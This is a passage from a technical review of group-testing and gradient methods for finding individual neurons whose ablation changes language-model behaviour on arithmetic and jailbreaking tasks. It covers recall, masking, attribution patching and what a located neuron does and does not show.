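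CHA can reduce running time by less than it reduces computation. Exhaustive ablation can run all its interventions at once because none depends on earlier results, while CHA has to finish one level of a tree before it can select the tests for the next. If a laboratory can run 1,000 interventions in parallel, exhaustive ablation of Qwen2-1.5B takes 44 rounds, and CHA takes about 12 when it searches all the layers together. For arithmetic, CHA would then be less than four times as fast, even though it uses 38 times fewer interventions.

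## Which neurons the search loses, and why

CHA found 791 of the 1,198 agonists that exhaustive ablation found across the ten matched comparisons, a recall of 66%. Whether it found a particular agonist depended mainly on the agonist's strength and on the regime. The table uses the three bands of strength that Sovrano and colleagues report. (The number 791 appears twice by coincidence.)

| Strength | Agonists | CHA found | Recall | Lost in positive regime | Lost in negative regime |
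|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 to 0.3 | 791 | 447 | 57% | 196 | 148 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 274 | 215 | 78% | 10 | 49 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 133 | 129 | 97% | 0 | 4 |
| All | 1,198 | 791 | 66% | 206 | 201 |

The reported headline recall of about 97% covers only the strongest band, which contains one in nine agonists. Two-thirds of the agonists are in the weakest band, so overall recall depends mostly on neurons that barely qualify as agonists.

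### Breaking a behaviour and producing one

The share of agonists that CHA found varied much more by regime than by strength. It found 766 of 972 (79%) in the positive regime, where ablation removes a behaviour, but only 25 of 226 (11%) in the negative regime, where ablation produces one.

| Behaviour | Model | Found, positive regime | Found, negative regime |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Arithmetic | Qwen2-7B | 120 of 160 | 11 of 168 |
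| Arithmetic | Qwen2-1.5B | 38 of 38 | 3 of 23 |
| Arithmetic | GPT-J | 298 of 398 | 10 of 16 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-7B | 120 of 140 | 0 of 8 |
| Jailbreaking | Qwen2-1.5B | 190 of 236 | 1 of 11 |

Recall was higher in the positive regime for all five task-model pairs. The two searches that used the least compute, both on jailbreaking in the negative regime, stopped early and found one agonist out of 19.

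Agonists in the negative regime tend to be weaker, but this explains very little of the gap. If CHA had found the same share of agonists in each strength band as it did in the positive regime, it would have found about 175 of the 226 in the negative regime.

CHA found all 121 strong agonists in the positive regime and 8 of 12 in the negative regime. With only 12 cases, a 95% confidence interval for recall in the negative regime runs from 35% to 90%, even if the cases are independent. Of those 12, CHA found seven of the eight in GPT-J and one of the four in the two Qwen2 models.

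The pooled figure for the negative regime also depends heavily on one search, since 168 of the 226 agonists come from arithmetic in Qwen2-7B under a single rule. That rule may have been an unlucky choice. Elsewhere, Sovrano and colleagues report finding 122 neurons in Qwen2-7B that repair wrong answers, after excluding neurons that ruin nearly everything. If this count combines the searches under all five rules, the other four must have done far better than the one in the comparison, which found 11.

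### Sampling error or masking

CHA can lose an agonist because of an unlucky sample of prompts, or because other neurons in the group cancel its effect. Both regimes use the same cut-off of 7 flips, so sampling error should affect them about equally, and the large gap in recall needs another explanation.

Sampling error can't explain the four lost strong agonists either. If a group's true flip rate is 50% on one slice, the chance that 6 or fewer of 64 prompts flip is about 5 in a trillion. CHA could lose such an agonist only through masking, where the group containing it flips far fewer prompts than the agonist does alone.

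Sampling error also seems unlikely to explain the losses among agonists of middling strength. At a true flip rate of 30%, the chance of losing an agonist to sampling error over 12 tests is less than 0.1%, yet in the negative regime CHA lost 49 agonists of middling strength and found fewer than ten.

The loss of the 196 weak agonists in the positive regime is harder to explain. The exhaustive run probably used the same test prompts as CHA. If so, every loss involves some masking, because other neurons must have undone at least 7 of the agonist's 13 or more flips.

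If the two runs used different prompts, sampling error could explain more of the misses. Some of the weak agonists may not be true agonists. A neuron with a true flip rate of 15% has about a 15% chance of flipping 13 or more of 64 prompts, and exhaustive ablation tests tens of thousands of neurons, so some could score that high by chance. When CHA then drops such a neuron, the comparison counts it as a miss.

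The stricter final step in one version of the pseudocode would also lower recall on new prompts. A neuron with a true flip rate of 25% on one slice and zero on the other would fail that step 16% of the time, and one at exactly 20% would fail almost half the time. CHA lost about 31% of the weak agonists in the positive regime, within that range. But the team does not seem to have applied the step in layer 4 of Qwen2-7B, where CHA kept a neuron well below the threshold.

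Sampling error and masking would both make recall rise with strength, so comparing recall across the strength bands is not enough to distinguish them. An agonist that flips 32 of 64 prompts is very unlikely to be missed because of sampling error, but it is also hard to mask, because other neurons would have to undo 26 of its flips.

This suggests setting the search threshold below the strength that matters to the researcher. In the positive regime, CHA missed only 10 of about 340 agonists with a strength of at least 0.3, a recall of 97%. Raising τ to 0.3 would reduce the compute the search needs, but CHA could then discard groups with up to 11 flips instead of 6. An agonist that flips 20 prompts would be missed if the rest of its group undid 9 of those flips, instead of the 14 required at the lower threshold.

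### Evidence of cancellation among hidden units

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) provides independent evidence of cancellation. Mishra ablated hidden MLP units in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and measured how much this raised the model's loss (its prediction error) on the tokens of its own reasoning. The experiment ablated 50 groups of 100 units and compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects.

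Ablating all the units in a group together made predictions worse in 90% of the 50 groups, even though the units' separate effects added up to an improvement in every group. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of that sum. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel.

That conclusion seems too strong. The median effect of a single unit was 0.000024, about a quarter of the smallest change the experiment could reliably measure. A tiny but consistent rounding error, added up 100 times, could also make all 50 sums negative. Mishra's reliability check fits this reading. Importance rankings from two halves of the data hardly agreed for single units (rank correlation 0.06) but agreed well for groups of 100 (0.78).

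The experiment is therefore better evidence that most single units have effects too small to measure than that those effects cancel. Agonists are exceptions by definition, since each one changes at least a fifth of the outcomes in a slice. Whether a group of ordinary neurons can hide an agonist is a separate question, and the evidence that it can is strongest in the negative regime.

### Why the negative regime is different

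Sovrano and colleagues argue that overtopping, where one or a few neurons account for most of a group's effect, occurs only in some regimes. They see it when ablation suppresses a behaviour the model has learned. When ablation strengthens the behaviour instead, or when the model is bad at the task, they find that large groups can have weak effects even if some of their neurons have clear effects alone. In these cases, CHA misses neurons whose effects are near the threshold.

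The results support the part about direction better than the part about learning. GPT-J solves 2% of the arithmetic prompts, yet CHA recovered 75% of its agonists in the positive regime, the same share as in Qwen2-7B, which solves 72%. CHA's recall in the negative regime is also highest in GPT-J. In that regime, the search loses most of the middle band as well as neurons near the threshold.

A simpler explanation is that nonsense output gets the label 0 in both tasks. It is a wrong answer to a sum, and the jailbreaking grader counts empty or irrelevant responses as safe. Ablating a large group may damage the model so badly that it produces nonsense on every prompt. In the positive regime, this flips every label from 1 to 0, so CHA keeps searching. In the negative regime, every label is already 0, so nothing flips and CHA discards the group.

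A single neuron whose ablation ruins all arithmetic can have the same effect. If it shares a layer with a neuron whose ablation repairs wrong answers, CHA drops the layer after one test and never makes the split that would have separated the two. Sovrano and colleagues warn that neurons with broad, catastrophic effects can hide others in large groups, especially in early layers.

In Qwen2-7B, however, the 50 strongest neurons that CHA found for breaking arithmetic are in only six of the 28 layers. Catastrophic neurons alone could explain the missing repair neurons only if most of the missing neurons were in those same few layers. If they aren't, ablating thousands of individually harmless coordinates together must often do enough damage to prevent repairs, which seems plausible. Neither explanation accounts for why CHA did comparatively well on GPT-J.

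The researchers also suggest that, for jailbreaking, several redundant mechanisms may support a refusal, so removing one rarely produces a harmful answer. This could explain why exhaustive ablation found only 19 agonists in the negative regime across the two Qwen2 models. It does not explain why CHA missed 18 of them, because all 19 had passed the threshold when ablated alone.

### Neurons that neither search can find

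Recall is measured against the exhaustive list, which also misses some neurons. If both searches use the same prompts, neither will find a neuron that matters only for a kind of sum missing from those prompts, and the omission will not lower recall.

The search also misses neurons that matter only in combination. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a procedure that looks for critical sets of neurons instead of single ones. It ranks neurons by their sensitivity to small changes in the input, then switches off more and more of them from the top of the ranking until the model's performance collapses. This needs far fewer tests than trying every combination. But it tests only sets taken from the top of the ranking, so the set it finds may include neurons that contribute nothing, and it may miss a damaging set whose members rank far apart.

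### Neurons lost before the search begins

Both searches also start from the candidates kept by EAP-IG, the gradient-based filter, so the comparison does not count an agonist as missed if the filter removed it.

The filter removed nothing in the main arithmetic runs on Qwen2-1.5B, but the larger models have more coordinates than the filter's default budget of 100,000. GPT-J has 114,688, so with that budget the filter must have removed at least 14,688. If agonists are as common among those as among the rest, about 58 neurons whose ablation breaks GPT-J's arithmetic never became candidates.

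This filter ranks neurons very differently from ablation, so it may remove important ones. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, Sovrano and colleagues compared the 50 coordinates with the highest EAP-IG scores to the 50 that, of those CHA found, spoiled the most correct answers when ablated.

| Layer | Top 50 by EAP-IG | Top 50 by ablation |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 7 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 34 |
| 4 | 0 | 8 |
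| 5 and 6 | 0 | 4 |
| 19 and 20 | 3 | 0 |
| 26 | 2 | 3 |
| 27 | 37 | 1 |

Layers 3 and 4 contain 42 of the top 50 neurons by ablation and none of the top 50 by EAP-IG. The two lists share one neuron, in layer 26. Only 9 of the top 50 by ablation are among the first 10,000 in the EAP-IG ranking. A random ranking of the model's 100,352 coordinates would put about five there. A filter that kept only those 10,000 would therefore lose 41 of the 50 neurons that CHA found most damaging to ablate.

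EAP-IG multiplies a gradient by the difference between a neuron's activations on two paired prompts, so it gives a low score to a neuron that behaves similarly on both, even if ablating that neuron would spoil the answer. Sovrano and colleagues also suggest that EAP-IG gives higher scores to neurons close to the output, whereas ablation finds earlier neurons that the rest of the computation depends on. Because of these differences, they use EAP-IG only to make a long list of candidates.

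For arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B, CHA found 37 agonists for which the rule learner could evaluate a rule when the shortlist had about 43,000 candidates, and 24 when it had 25,000. The smaller list left out 42% of the candidates and the search found 35% fewer of these agonists, which is not much better than removing candidates at random.

A third run, with a nominal 80,000 candidates, found 34 agonists. It cannot have included new neurons, because the default run already covered every neuron. The difference between 37 and 34 probably reflects variation between runs, and the fall to 24 is considerably larger.

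Sovrano and colleagues read the test more favourably because they focus on rule quality. They score each rule by how well it agrees with the actual flips, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is chance. Eighteen neurons had a rule scoring at least 0.6 with both the default and the doubled budget, and 15 did with the halved one. That is reassuring for someone who wants a few neurons with readable rules, but anyone who wants a complete list of agonists should keep all the candidates, particularly since a halving search gains so little from a shorter list.

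### Checking a search for losses

A laboratory that uses CHA to avoid exhaustive ablation will not have an exhaustive list to compare with, but it could still look for signs that the search missed neurons. The first four checks below are proposals that Sovrano and colleagues did not test.

A researcher can audit a search by picking neurons at random from the discarded groups and ablating each one separately. For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, CHA missed 157 agonists in the negative regime. If nearly all of the model's coordinates were candidates, about 1,900 random checks would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, with 2% of the interventions that exhaustive ablation needs. The same audit would have had only a 14% chance of finding any of the eight agonists that CHA missed in jailbreaking. Audits can reveal that a search missed many agonists, but showing that a list is complete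 takes many interventions. Ruling out 40 or more missed agonists among 43,000 candidates with 95% confidence takes about 3,100 checks with no hits, almost three times as many interventions as the arithmetic search used in Qwen2-1.5B.

Testing every coordinate in one layer of Qwen2-1.5B takes 1,536 interventions. This measures recall in that layer directly and shows whether ablating the whole layer hides agonists. The best choice is a layer that CHA discarded at the first test, because masking would do the most harm there. One layer may not represent the others. In Qwen2-7B, for example, strong agonists are concentrated in layers 3 and 4.

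A search that starts with a whole layer always groups a repair neuron with any neurons in that layer that ruin everything. Starting with smaller groups makes this less likely. If a layer of 1,536 coordinates contains ten ruinous neurons in random positions, a repair neuron has a 66% chance of being in a group of 64 without any of them. Qwen2-1.5B's coordinates fit into 672 groups of this size. If separation holds, a search that starts with these groups needs at most 1,128 interventions to find 38 agonists, about the same number as CHA used. Groups of 16 raise the chance to 91%, but the first round alone then takes 2,688 interventions.

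Repeating the search with new random groups can separate an agonist from a neuron that cancels it. Suppose the whole layer tests positive because of other agonists, but any smaller group containing both neurons tests negative. A random split separates the pair about half the time, so four searches would find the agonist about 94% of the time. Regrouping doesn't help when CHA discards a layer at the first test, because the first group is always the whole layer. In the negative regime, researchers would therefore also need to start with smaller groups.

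**Testing every combination in a small group** can explain why the group tests positive even though both of its halves test negative. Shilov and colleagues showed that this is practical on a small scale. Besides the "an" group, they tested every subset of three other groups of hidden units, using 100 prompts for each group. Two of these groups, for plural endings and for choosing between "there is" and "there are", have nine units each, which gives 512 subsets. The third, for copying from earlier text, has seven units and 128 subsets. A group of 20 units has more than a million subsets, so the halving search has to narrow the group down first.

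## Gradient estimates and random-subset ablation as alternatives

Two alternatives to a halving search also avoid testing every neuron separately. A gradient calculation can estimate the effects of all neurons at once, without ablating any. Researchers can also ablate many random, overlapping subsets and work out each neuron's effect from the results. Kramár and colleagues compared both approaches with grouped searches on language models of up to 12 billion parameters, and gradient estimates clearly performed best. But they measured a different outcome and used a different kind of ablation from CHA, so their results don't show which method is best at finding agonists.

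### Attribution patching

A gradient measures how quickly an outcome changes when a neuron's activation changes by a tiny amount. Attribution patching multiplies that rate by the full change an ablation would make. It uses a clean prompt, on which the behaviour occurs, and a reference prompt, which supplies the replacement value:

estimated effect = (activation on reference prompt − activation on clean prompt) × gradient on clean prompt

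Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on the clean prompt and 1 on the reference prompt, and raising it by one unit would lower the model's loss by 0.4. The gradient is −0.4, so the estimated increase in loss from replacing 3 with 1 is (1 − 3) × (−0.4) = 0.8.

The method needs a forward pass on each prompt in a pair and one backward pass, which computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every neuron. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the estimates for one pair require about as much computation as four forward passes. For the 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B, these estimates would replace 2.7 billion forward passes.

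The estimate is exact if the loss changes linearly as the activation moves from one value to the other. Kramár and colleagues found two common situations in which the estimate is badly wrong, making an important component look unimportant.

One way gradient estimates fail is saturation, where the function is almost flat at the clean value but not at the replacement value. Attention weights often saturate. For example, the logistic function is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at an input of 6. If the input is lowered from 6 to −2, the gradient at 6 gives an estimated reduction in output of 0.02, but the true reduction is 0.88. The remedy is to recalculate the attention weights exactly and use gradients only for the rest of the model, which adds less computation than two forward passes. Saturation matters less for MLP hidden units because they are measured after the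 nonlinearity, where their relation to the loss is closer to a straight line.

Gradient estimates can also fail because of cancellation, when a neuron's direct effect on the output through the residual stream nearly offsets its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5%, the estimated total falls to 0.0025, a twentieth of the true value.

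To reduce this problem, the researchers repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries the indirect effect stops it from cancelling the direct effect. On one prompt, this greatly improved the rankings of three important neurons that ordinary attribution patching had underrated. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects. The third had no direct effect, so the cancellation may have been between different indirect paths.

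Attribution patching with both corrections is called AtP*. The extra backward passes are a noticeable cost, though still tiny compared with testing every neuron.

### Grouped search on the Pythia models

Because gradient estimates can be wrong, Kramár and colleagues use them only to decide the order in which to test neurons. They then patch neurons individually, starting with the highest estimate. This step, called verification, takes one forward pass to remove a false positive. Finding an underrated neuron takes more passes, because the researchers must first test every neuron ranked above it.

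The methods are compared by the cost of verified recall, which is the number of forward passes, including those used for the estimates, needed to test all K neurons with the largest true effects. With a perfect ranking, this takes K passes. Brute force in random order takes K(N + 1)/(K + 1) passes on average, which is already about 91% of N when K is 10.

The comparison included three methods that patch neurons in groups. The simplest, Blocks, works as follows:

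1. Assign all neurons at random to blocks of equal size.
2. Patch each block as a whole and record the size of the change in loss.
3. Starting with the block that had the largest effect, patch its members individually, then move on to the next block until the budget runs out.

Blocks is similar to Dorfman's two-round design, except that it ranks the groups instead of dividing them into positive and negative. The researchers tried block sizes from 2 to 250. If group effects perfectly identified the blocks containing important neurons, the best block size for finding 38 such neurons among 43,008 would be about 34, and the search would take at most about 2,560 tests.

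The Hierarchical method nests the blocks inside larger blocks. It repeatedly patches the highest-priority group in a queue and adds that group's parts to the queue. A part's priority is the smallest effect measured among the groups that contain it. The method splits each group into three parts because this minimizes the number of tests needed to follow one important neuron down the tree. With B parts per group, that number is B log_B N. Among whole numbers, it is smallest at B = 3, where it is about 5% lower than at B = 2.

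Unlike CHA, Hierarchical never discards a group. It moves a group with a small effect towards the back of the queue, so it finds a masked neuron later, unless the budget runs out first.

The subsampling method patches random, overlapping subsets of neurons. Each neuron has a fixed probability of being included in a subset, set to 1% or 3% because larger values did consistently worse. The method then ranks each neuron by the size of the difference between the average effect of the subsets that include it and the average effect of those that don't.

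All three methods assume that patching a group changes the loss by about the sum of its members' separate effects. Opposite effects in the same block can therefore cancel.

The tests used four models from Pythia, a family of open models built for research, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the model had to name the country Barcelona is in, and the replacement activations came from a prompt about Beijing. In others, it had to choose between names or between "a" and "an". One test used ordinary text paired with unrelated text. The outcome was always the loss on a single next token.

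The grouped methods beat brute force, attribution patching beat both, and AtP* improved on it further. Gradient estimates were only slightly worse on the unrelated texts, so they did not depend on carefully matched prompts. When the goal was to find 90% of the most important neurons instead of all of them, the few that AtP* underrated mattered much less.

Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary attribution patching for neurons when the set of prompts is large, because cancellation varies between prompts and tends to average out. If gradients are unsuitable, they suggest Blocks for a single prompt pair and Subsampling for a large set. Blocks and Hierarchical must run each group on every prompt pair, while Subsampling can draw a new pair for each subset.

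### Why flips could change the result

Gradients can't directly estimate the flips that CHA measures. A small change in activation nearly always leaves the label unchanged, so the label's gradient is zero. Researchers therefore have to use a smooth outcome such as the loss or the margin, which can change the ranking of neurons even if every estimate is exact.

Suppose the margin is 1 on every prompt. Ablating neuron *a* lowers it by 0.9 on all prompts, which flips none of them. Ablating neuron *b* lowers it by 2 on 30% of the prompts and has no effect on the others, so it flips 30%. The average effect is 0.9 for *a* and 0.6 for *b*, so a gradient method that estimated average effects perfectly would rank *a* higher, although only *b* is an agonist.

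Kramár and colleagues also use a different replacement value, the neuron's activation on a reference prompt. They expect their results to carry over to mean ablation but did not test this. Substituting the mean into the formula is easy, but it could change the ranking considerably, especially for neurons with similar activations on both prompts.

Arithmetic answers can also be several tokens long. The model chooses each token and adds it to the text before choosing the next, and a gradient cannot pass through these choices. Ablation directly measures how they change the answer.

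The grouped methods on Pythia are also imperfect stand-ins for CHA. They mix neurons from different layers and rely on additivity, whereas CHA requires only the absence of masking. Overlapping flip rates, as in the union-of-flips model, violate additivity without hiding any agonist. But Hierarchical could use the exact size of every change in loss, which is more informative than a yes or no. These differences make it hard to say whether CHA would have done better or worse than Hierarchical in the same test.

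### Working out single effects from random subsets

The logic of Subsampling is easiest to see with a simple model of interactions. Let I(i) be the effect of patching neuron *i* alone, and let σ(i, j) be the extra effect of patching *i* and *j* together. The effect of a subset S is then

I(S) = Σ I(i) + Σ σ(i, j)

where the first sum covers the neurons in S and the second covers the pairs in S. Each neuron enters the subset independently with probability p, so any given pair enters with probability p².

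Now take a particular neuron *n*. In the next two expressions, *i* and *j* stand for neurons other than *n*. Subsets that contain *n* have an average effect of

I(n) + p Σ I(i) + p Σ σ(n, i) + p² Σ σ(i, j)

Subsets without *n* have an average effect of

p Σ I(i) + p² Σ σ(i, j)

Subtracting the second average from the first leaves

I(n) + p Σ σ(n, i)

If there are no interactions, the estimate is correct on average. Otherwise its bias is p times the sum of *n*'s interactions with all other neurons. In a large model, tiny interactions can add up. If *n* has 40,000 interactions that average 0.001, the bias is 0.4 at p = 1% and 1.2 at p = 3%. This may help explain why larger subsets did worse on Pythia.

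Random subsets handle masking much better than fixed groups. Suppose ablating one neuron flips every prompt, but ablating it together with a second neuron flips nothing. If each neuron is included with probability p = 3%, then 97% of the subsets that contain the first neuron leave out the second. The first neuron has an effect of 1 and the interaction is −1, so the first neuron's estimated effect is 1 − 0.03 = 0.97. This works only if the subsets are small enough for the model to keep functioning, because when ablating a typical subset ruins every answer, the effect of any single neuron in it can't be measured.

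Backup neurons remain hard to find. If ablating either of two neurons does nothing but ablating both lowers the margin by 2, the estimate for each is only −0.06 at p = 3%. Raising p to 50% would change the estimate to −1, but ablating half of a model's neurons would probably destroy the behaviour.

The main cost of Subsampling is noise, because every subset contains many other neurons. Suppose effects are additive and every subset runs on the same prompts. The other neurons then contribute a variance of p(1 − p) Σ I(i)² to each result. Comparing the pm subsets that contain a neuron with the (1 − p)m that do not gives a standard error of about

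√(Σ I(i)² / m)

where *m* is the number of subsets. The value of p cancels out.

If 38 neurons each had an effect of 1 on the margin and 42,970 others each had an effect of 0.05 in either direction, about 5,200 subsets would reduce the standard error of each estimate to one sixth of the larger effect. A cut-off at four standard errors would then find about 98% of the 38 and include a handful of the others, which verification would remove. If the weak neurons had no effect, about 1,300 subsets would be enough. These numbers are not far from the 1,130 interventions that CHA used for arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B, but flips are not additive, so a real search might need many more.

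### A limit on the largest neuron missed

Random subsets can also show how much a ranking might have missed. Kramár and colleagues set aside the neurons that AtP* ranks highest, 1,024 of them in their examples, and patch random subsets of the rest. For each remaining neuron, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least some size θ. The test statistic is

t = (θ − |estimated effect|) / standard error

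A large value is evidence that the neuron's effect is smaller than θ. To conclude that no missed neuron has an effect of θ or more, the researchers have to reject the hypothesis for every neuron, so the weakest rejection determines the overall confidence. They then search for the smallest θ that passes at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

The procedure needs no correction for the number of neurons. If some neuron does have an effect of at least θ, the procedure is wrong only if it also rejects the hypothesis for that neuron, which happens at most 1% of the time at the 99% level.

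The bound is still looser when there are many neurons, because one of them will have a large estimate by chance. Among 43,000 estimates that are pure noise, the largest is typically about 4.3 standard errors from zero, and 99% confidence adds another 2.3 standard errors. In the example with 38 important neurons, 5,200 subsets of the other neurons would give a bound of about 1, just enough to rule out another neuron as strong as the 38. Halving the bound would take about four times as many subsets.

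In one example on Pythia-12B, the bound showed the size of the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where AtP* had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as the researchers added subsets. When they averaged over a set of prompts, this check took much less computation than testing 1,024 neurons individually on every prompt pair.

The method assumes that the estimates are roughly unbiased and the results are close to normally distributed. It bounds a neuron's average effect on the loss, not its flip rate. A laboratory could apply the same procedure to flip rates after a CHA search, although saturation would then violate additivity. Unlike checking random neurons individually, the method tests hundreds of discarded neurons at once with every subset.

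### Regression, interactions and Shapley values

Several other methods ablate many subsets and fit a model to the results. *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (Shah, Ilyas and Madry, 2024) ablates random sets of components and fits a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were ablated. Each coefficient estimates one component's contribution to the output.

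Ordinary regression with a coefficient for each of N neurons needs at least N + 1 runs, so it saves no runs over exhaustive ablation. A sparse regression, which sets most coefficients to zero, can use far fewer runs if only a few neurons matter and their effects are nearly additive. For k important neurons, the number of runs then grows roughly in proportion to k log N, as in adaptive group testing.

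The joint effect of changing two components can differ greatly from the sum of their separate effects. Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, changed pairs of attention heads and pairs of MLP layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect was clearly larger than the sum for some pairs and smaller for others. They conclude that linear approximations do not hold in general, though they tested only particular tasks and outcomes.

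*SPEX* (2025) includes interactions in the fitted model. Estimating every interaction separately is impractical because 43,008 neurons form about 925 million pairs. SPEX assumes that few interactions matter and chooses its subsets so that a decoding algorithm, similar to those that correct errors in digital messages, can recover them. It is mainly used to explain which parts of a text influenced a model, with up to about a thousand parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) fits decision trees to the results of random ablations and reads the interactions from the trees, which takes about a tenth as many runs as SPEX. The paper also applies this method to attention heads, but searching tens of thousands of neurons is a much larger problem.

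An older approach, *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020), averages the effect of removing a neuron over every order in which the neurons could be removed one at a time. This gives some credit to neurons that back each other up, because each is removed after the other in half of the orders. Calculating the average exactly would require testing every possible subset of neurons, and even one random order takes about N runs. *Neuron Shapley* therefore uses a bandit algorithm, which keeps sampling neurons that might be among the most important and stops sampling those that clearly are not. Removing the 30 filters it ranked highest destroyed the accuracy of Inception-v3, an image classifier.

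### Benchmarks and audits from 2025 and 2026

Later comparisons mostly support gradient methods, but they measure somewhat different things. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for methods that locate circuits. It keeps the connections a method ranks highest, replaces the rest with values from another prompt, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. It repeats this at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so that a method cannot score well through a lucky choice of size. Attribution methods and mask optimization, which learns which parts to keep, did best.

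A method can get a good circuit score without being able to find agonists, since a circuit may consist mostly of small contributors. A method could also include every agonist in a circuit and still score poorly because it left out too many of the other parts.

Yan and colleagues look for sets of components with the largest joint effect. Their method gives each component a coefficient between 0 and 1, where 0 leaves the component unchanged and 1 replaces it with its value from another prompt. Gradient descent adjusts all the coefficients together, while a growing penalty pushes most of them to 0 and the rest to 1.

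They tested it on GPT-2 medium. The study's 24,576 "MLP neurons" are output coordinates, the same kind of neuron that CHA searches. They measured how far an intervention shifted the model's odds between "he" and "she" after sentences about professions. The table shows results for sets of up to 5% of the neurons. The running times cover each method's whole experiment.

| Method | Interventions required | Time | Size of shift |
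|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of 1,000 random sets | 1,000 | 0.71 hours | 0.48 |
| Strongest single neurons | 24,576 | 17.37 hours | 103 |
| Adding the best neuron repeatedly | about 29 million | over 2 days | not reported |
| Learned dials | none; uses gradient descent | 0.07 hours | 68 million |

The second method is exhaustive ablation followed by selecting the top-ranked neurons. Learning the dials was about 250 times faster and found a set with a far larger joint effect. However, a shift of 68 million probably means the intervention made one of the pronouns almost impossible, and it may have damaged the model in other ways. Learning the dials also doesn't show whether any neuron in the set matters alone, so anyone looking for agonists would still need to test them individually.

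In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared seven ways of ranking neurons. They switched neurons off by zeroing rows of a model's weight matrices. Depending on the matrix, a row corresponds to an MLP-output coordinate, an input to a hidden unit or a part of an attention block. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should do little harm.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers removed the lowest-ranked 30% of rows and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity was 98 when rows were ranked by integrated gradients, 830 by layer-wise relevance propagation (which traces credit for the output back through the layers), and about 140,000 by average activation.

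Ranking by average activation nonetheless gave almost the same order with 8 calibration texts as with 128 (a rank correlation of 0.994), whereas relevance propagation was less consistent (0.913). A laboratory therefore has to ablate some neurons to validate a ranking, because getting the same ranking on new prompts does not show that it is correct.

Agreement between methods is also an unreliable check. For refusal of harmful requests, integrated gradients and relevance propagation shared only 3–6% of their top-ranked rows, but removing either set made the models refuse more often. Removing random rows from the same layers had a much weaker effect in the model where the researchers tested this. The experiment removed many rows together, so a search for single agonists could not rely on either list.

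Software now makes it easy to rank individual neurons by gradient. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, which can run EAP-IG on MLP-output coordinates, the default, or on hidden units. None of CircuitKIT's 13 discovery algorithms is a group-testing search. One of them, ACDC, removes connections one at a time and keeps those whose removal changes the outcome too much. This avoids a gradient approximation but takes a forward pass for every connection it considers.

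### Group testing and gradients at equal cost

None of these newer studies compares group testing with gradients at equal computation. The Pythia experiments remain the closest test, since their compute totals include both the estimates and the verification, but they measured loss on one token instead of flips.

Sovrano and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison for arithmetic in Qwen2-7B. In the positive regime, CHA used 1.96% as many interventions as exhaustive ablation, or at most about 1,970. With the same amount of compute, EAP-IG followed by individual tests could cover only about the first 1,900 neurons in its ranking. Even the first 10,000 include just 9 of the 50 strongest neurons that CHA found, so the gradient ranking would find at most those 9. This is still true if the 50 came from searches under all five rules, because five such searches would take fewer than 10,000 interventions.

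The comparison favours CHA somewhat, because CHA selected the 50 neurons. The bias is probably small, since CHA missed none of the strongest agonists in the matched exhaustive run.

A larger concern is that EAP-IG compares paired prompts instead of estimating the effect of mean ablation. A fairer gradient method would use the difference between a neuron's activation and its mean, and take the gradient of the margin between the right answer and the best wrong one. Averaging over prompts could hide neurons that matter on only some of them, so the method should also estimate the effect on each prompt and count the prompts where that effect exceeds the margin. For a one-token answer, this would take about as much compute as three interventions.

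Testing this would take almost no new computation, because the ten exhaustive runs already measured the strength of every candidate. Researchers could calculate the new ranking and count how many neurons, starting from the top, they would have to test to match CHA's recall in each comparison. The negative regime would be especially informative, because CHA missed most of the agonists there and a gradient estimate does not depend on which neurons share a group.

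## What a located neuron does and does not show

A located neuron is one whose ablation changed the model's behaviour on some of the test prompts. It is easy to read more into this than the experiment supports, because calling a neuron important can mean at least four things:

- necessity: the behaviour fails without the neuron
- sufficiency: the neuron can produce the behaviour without the others
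- uniqueness: no other neuron or group of neurons could do the same job
- specificity: the neuron serves this behaviour in particular

Suppose a model needs neurons *a* and *b* to add two numbers, and also needs *a* to write anything. Ablating either neuron makes the model get every sum wrong, so both are necessary for addition. Neither is sufficient on its own, and *a* is not specific to addition. CHA would return both with a strength of 1, and its results would not distinguish them.

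CHA tests only the first claim. Sovrano and colleagues describe their main guarantee as "evidence of necessity under ablation, not sufficiency, uniqueness, or minimality". Even the necessity is partial, since ablating an agonist with a strength of 0.2 leaves at least 80% of the outcomes unchanged on both slices. In the negative regime, the neuron's usual activation is necessary for the failure. If ablating it corrects a wrong sum, the rest of the model could already compute that sum.

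*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes noising, which tests necessity by putting a disrupted value into a working run, from denoising, which tests sufficiency by putting a working value into a disrupted run. CHA tests only necessity. The 38 agonists in Qwen2-1.5B would probably fail a sufficiency test, since circuits that preserve a behaviour need far more than 38 output coordinates.

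### What union coverage counts

Sovrano and colleagues report that ablating the located agonists eliminates 97.6–100% of the correct sums and successful jailbreaks. This sounds like the result of switching them all off together, but the figure is what they call union coverage:

coverage = share of a regime's prompts that at least one located neuron flips when ablated alone

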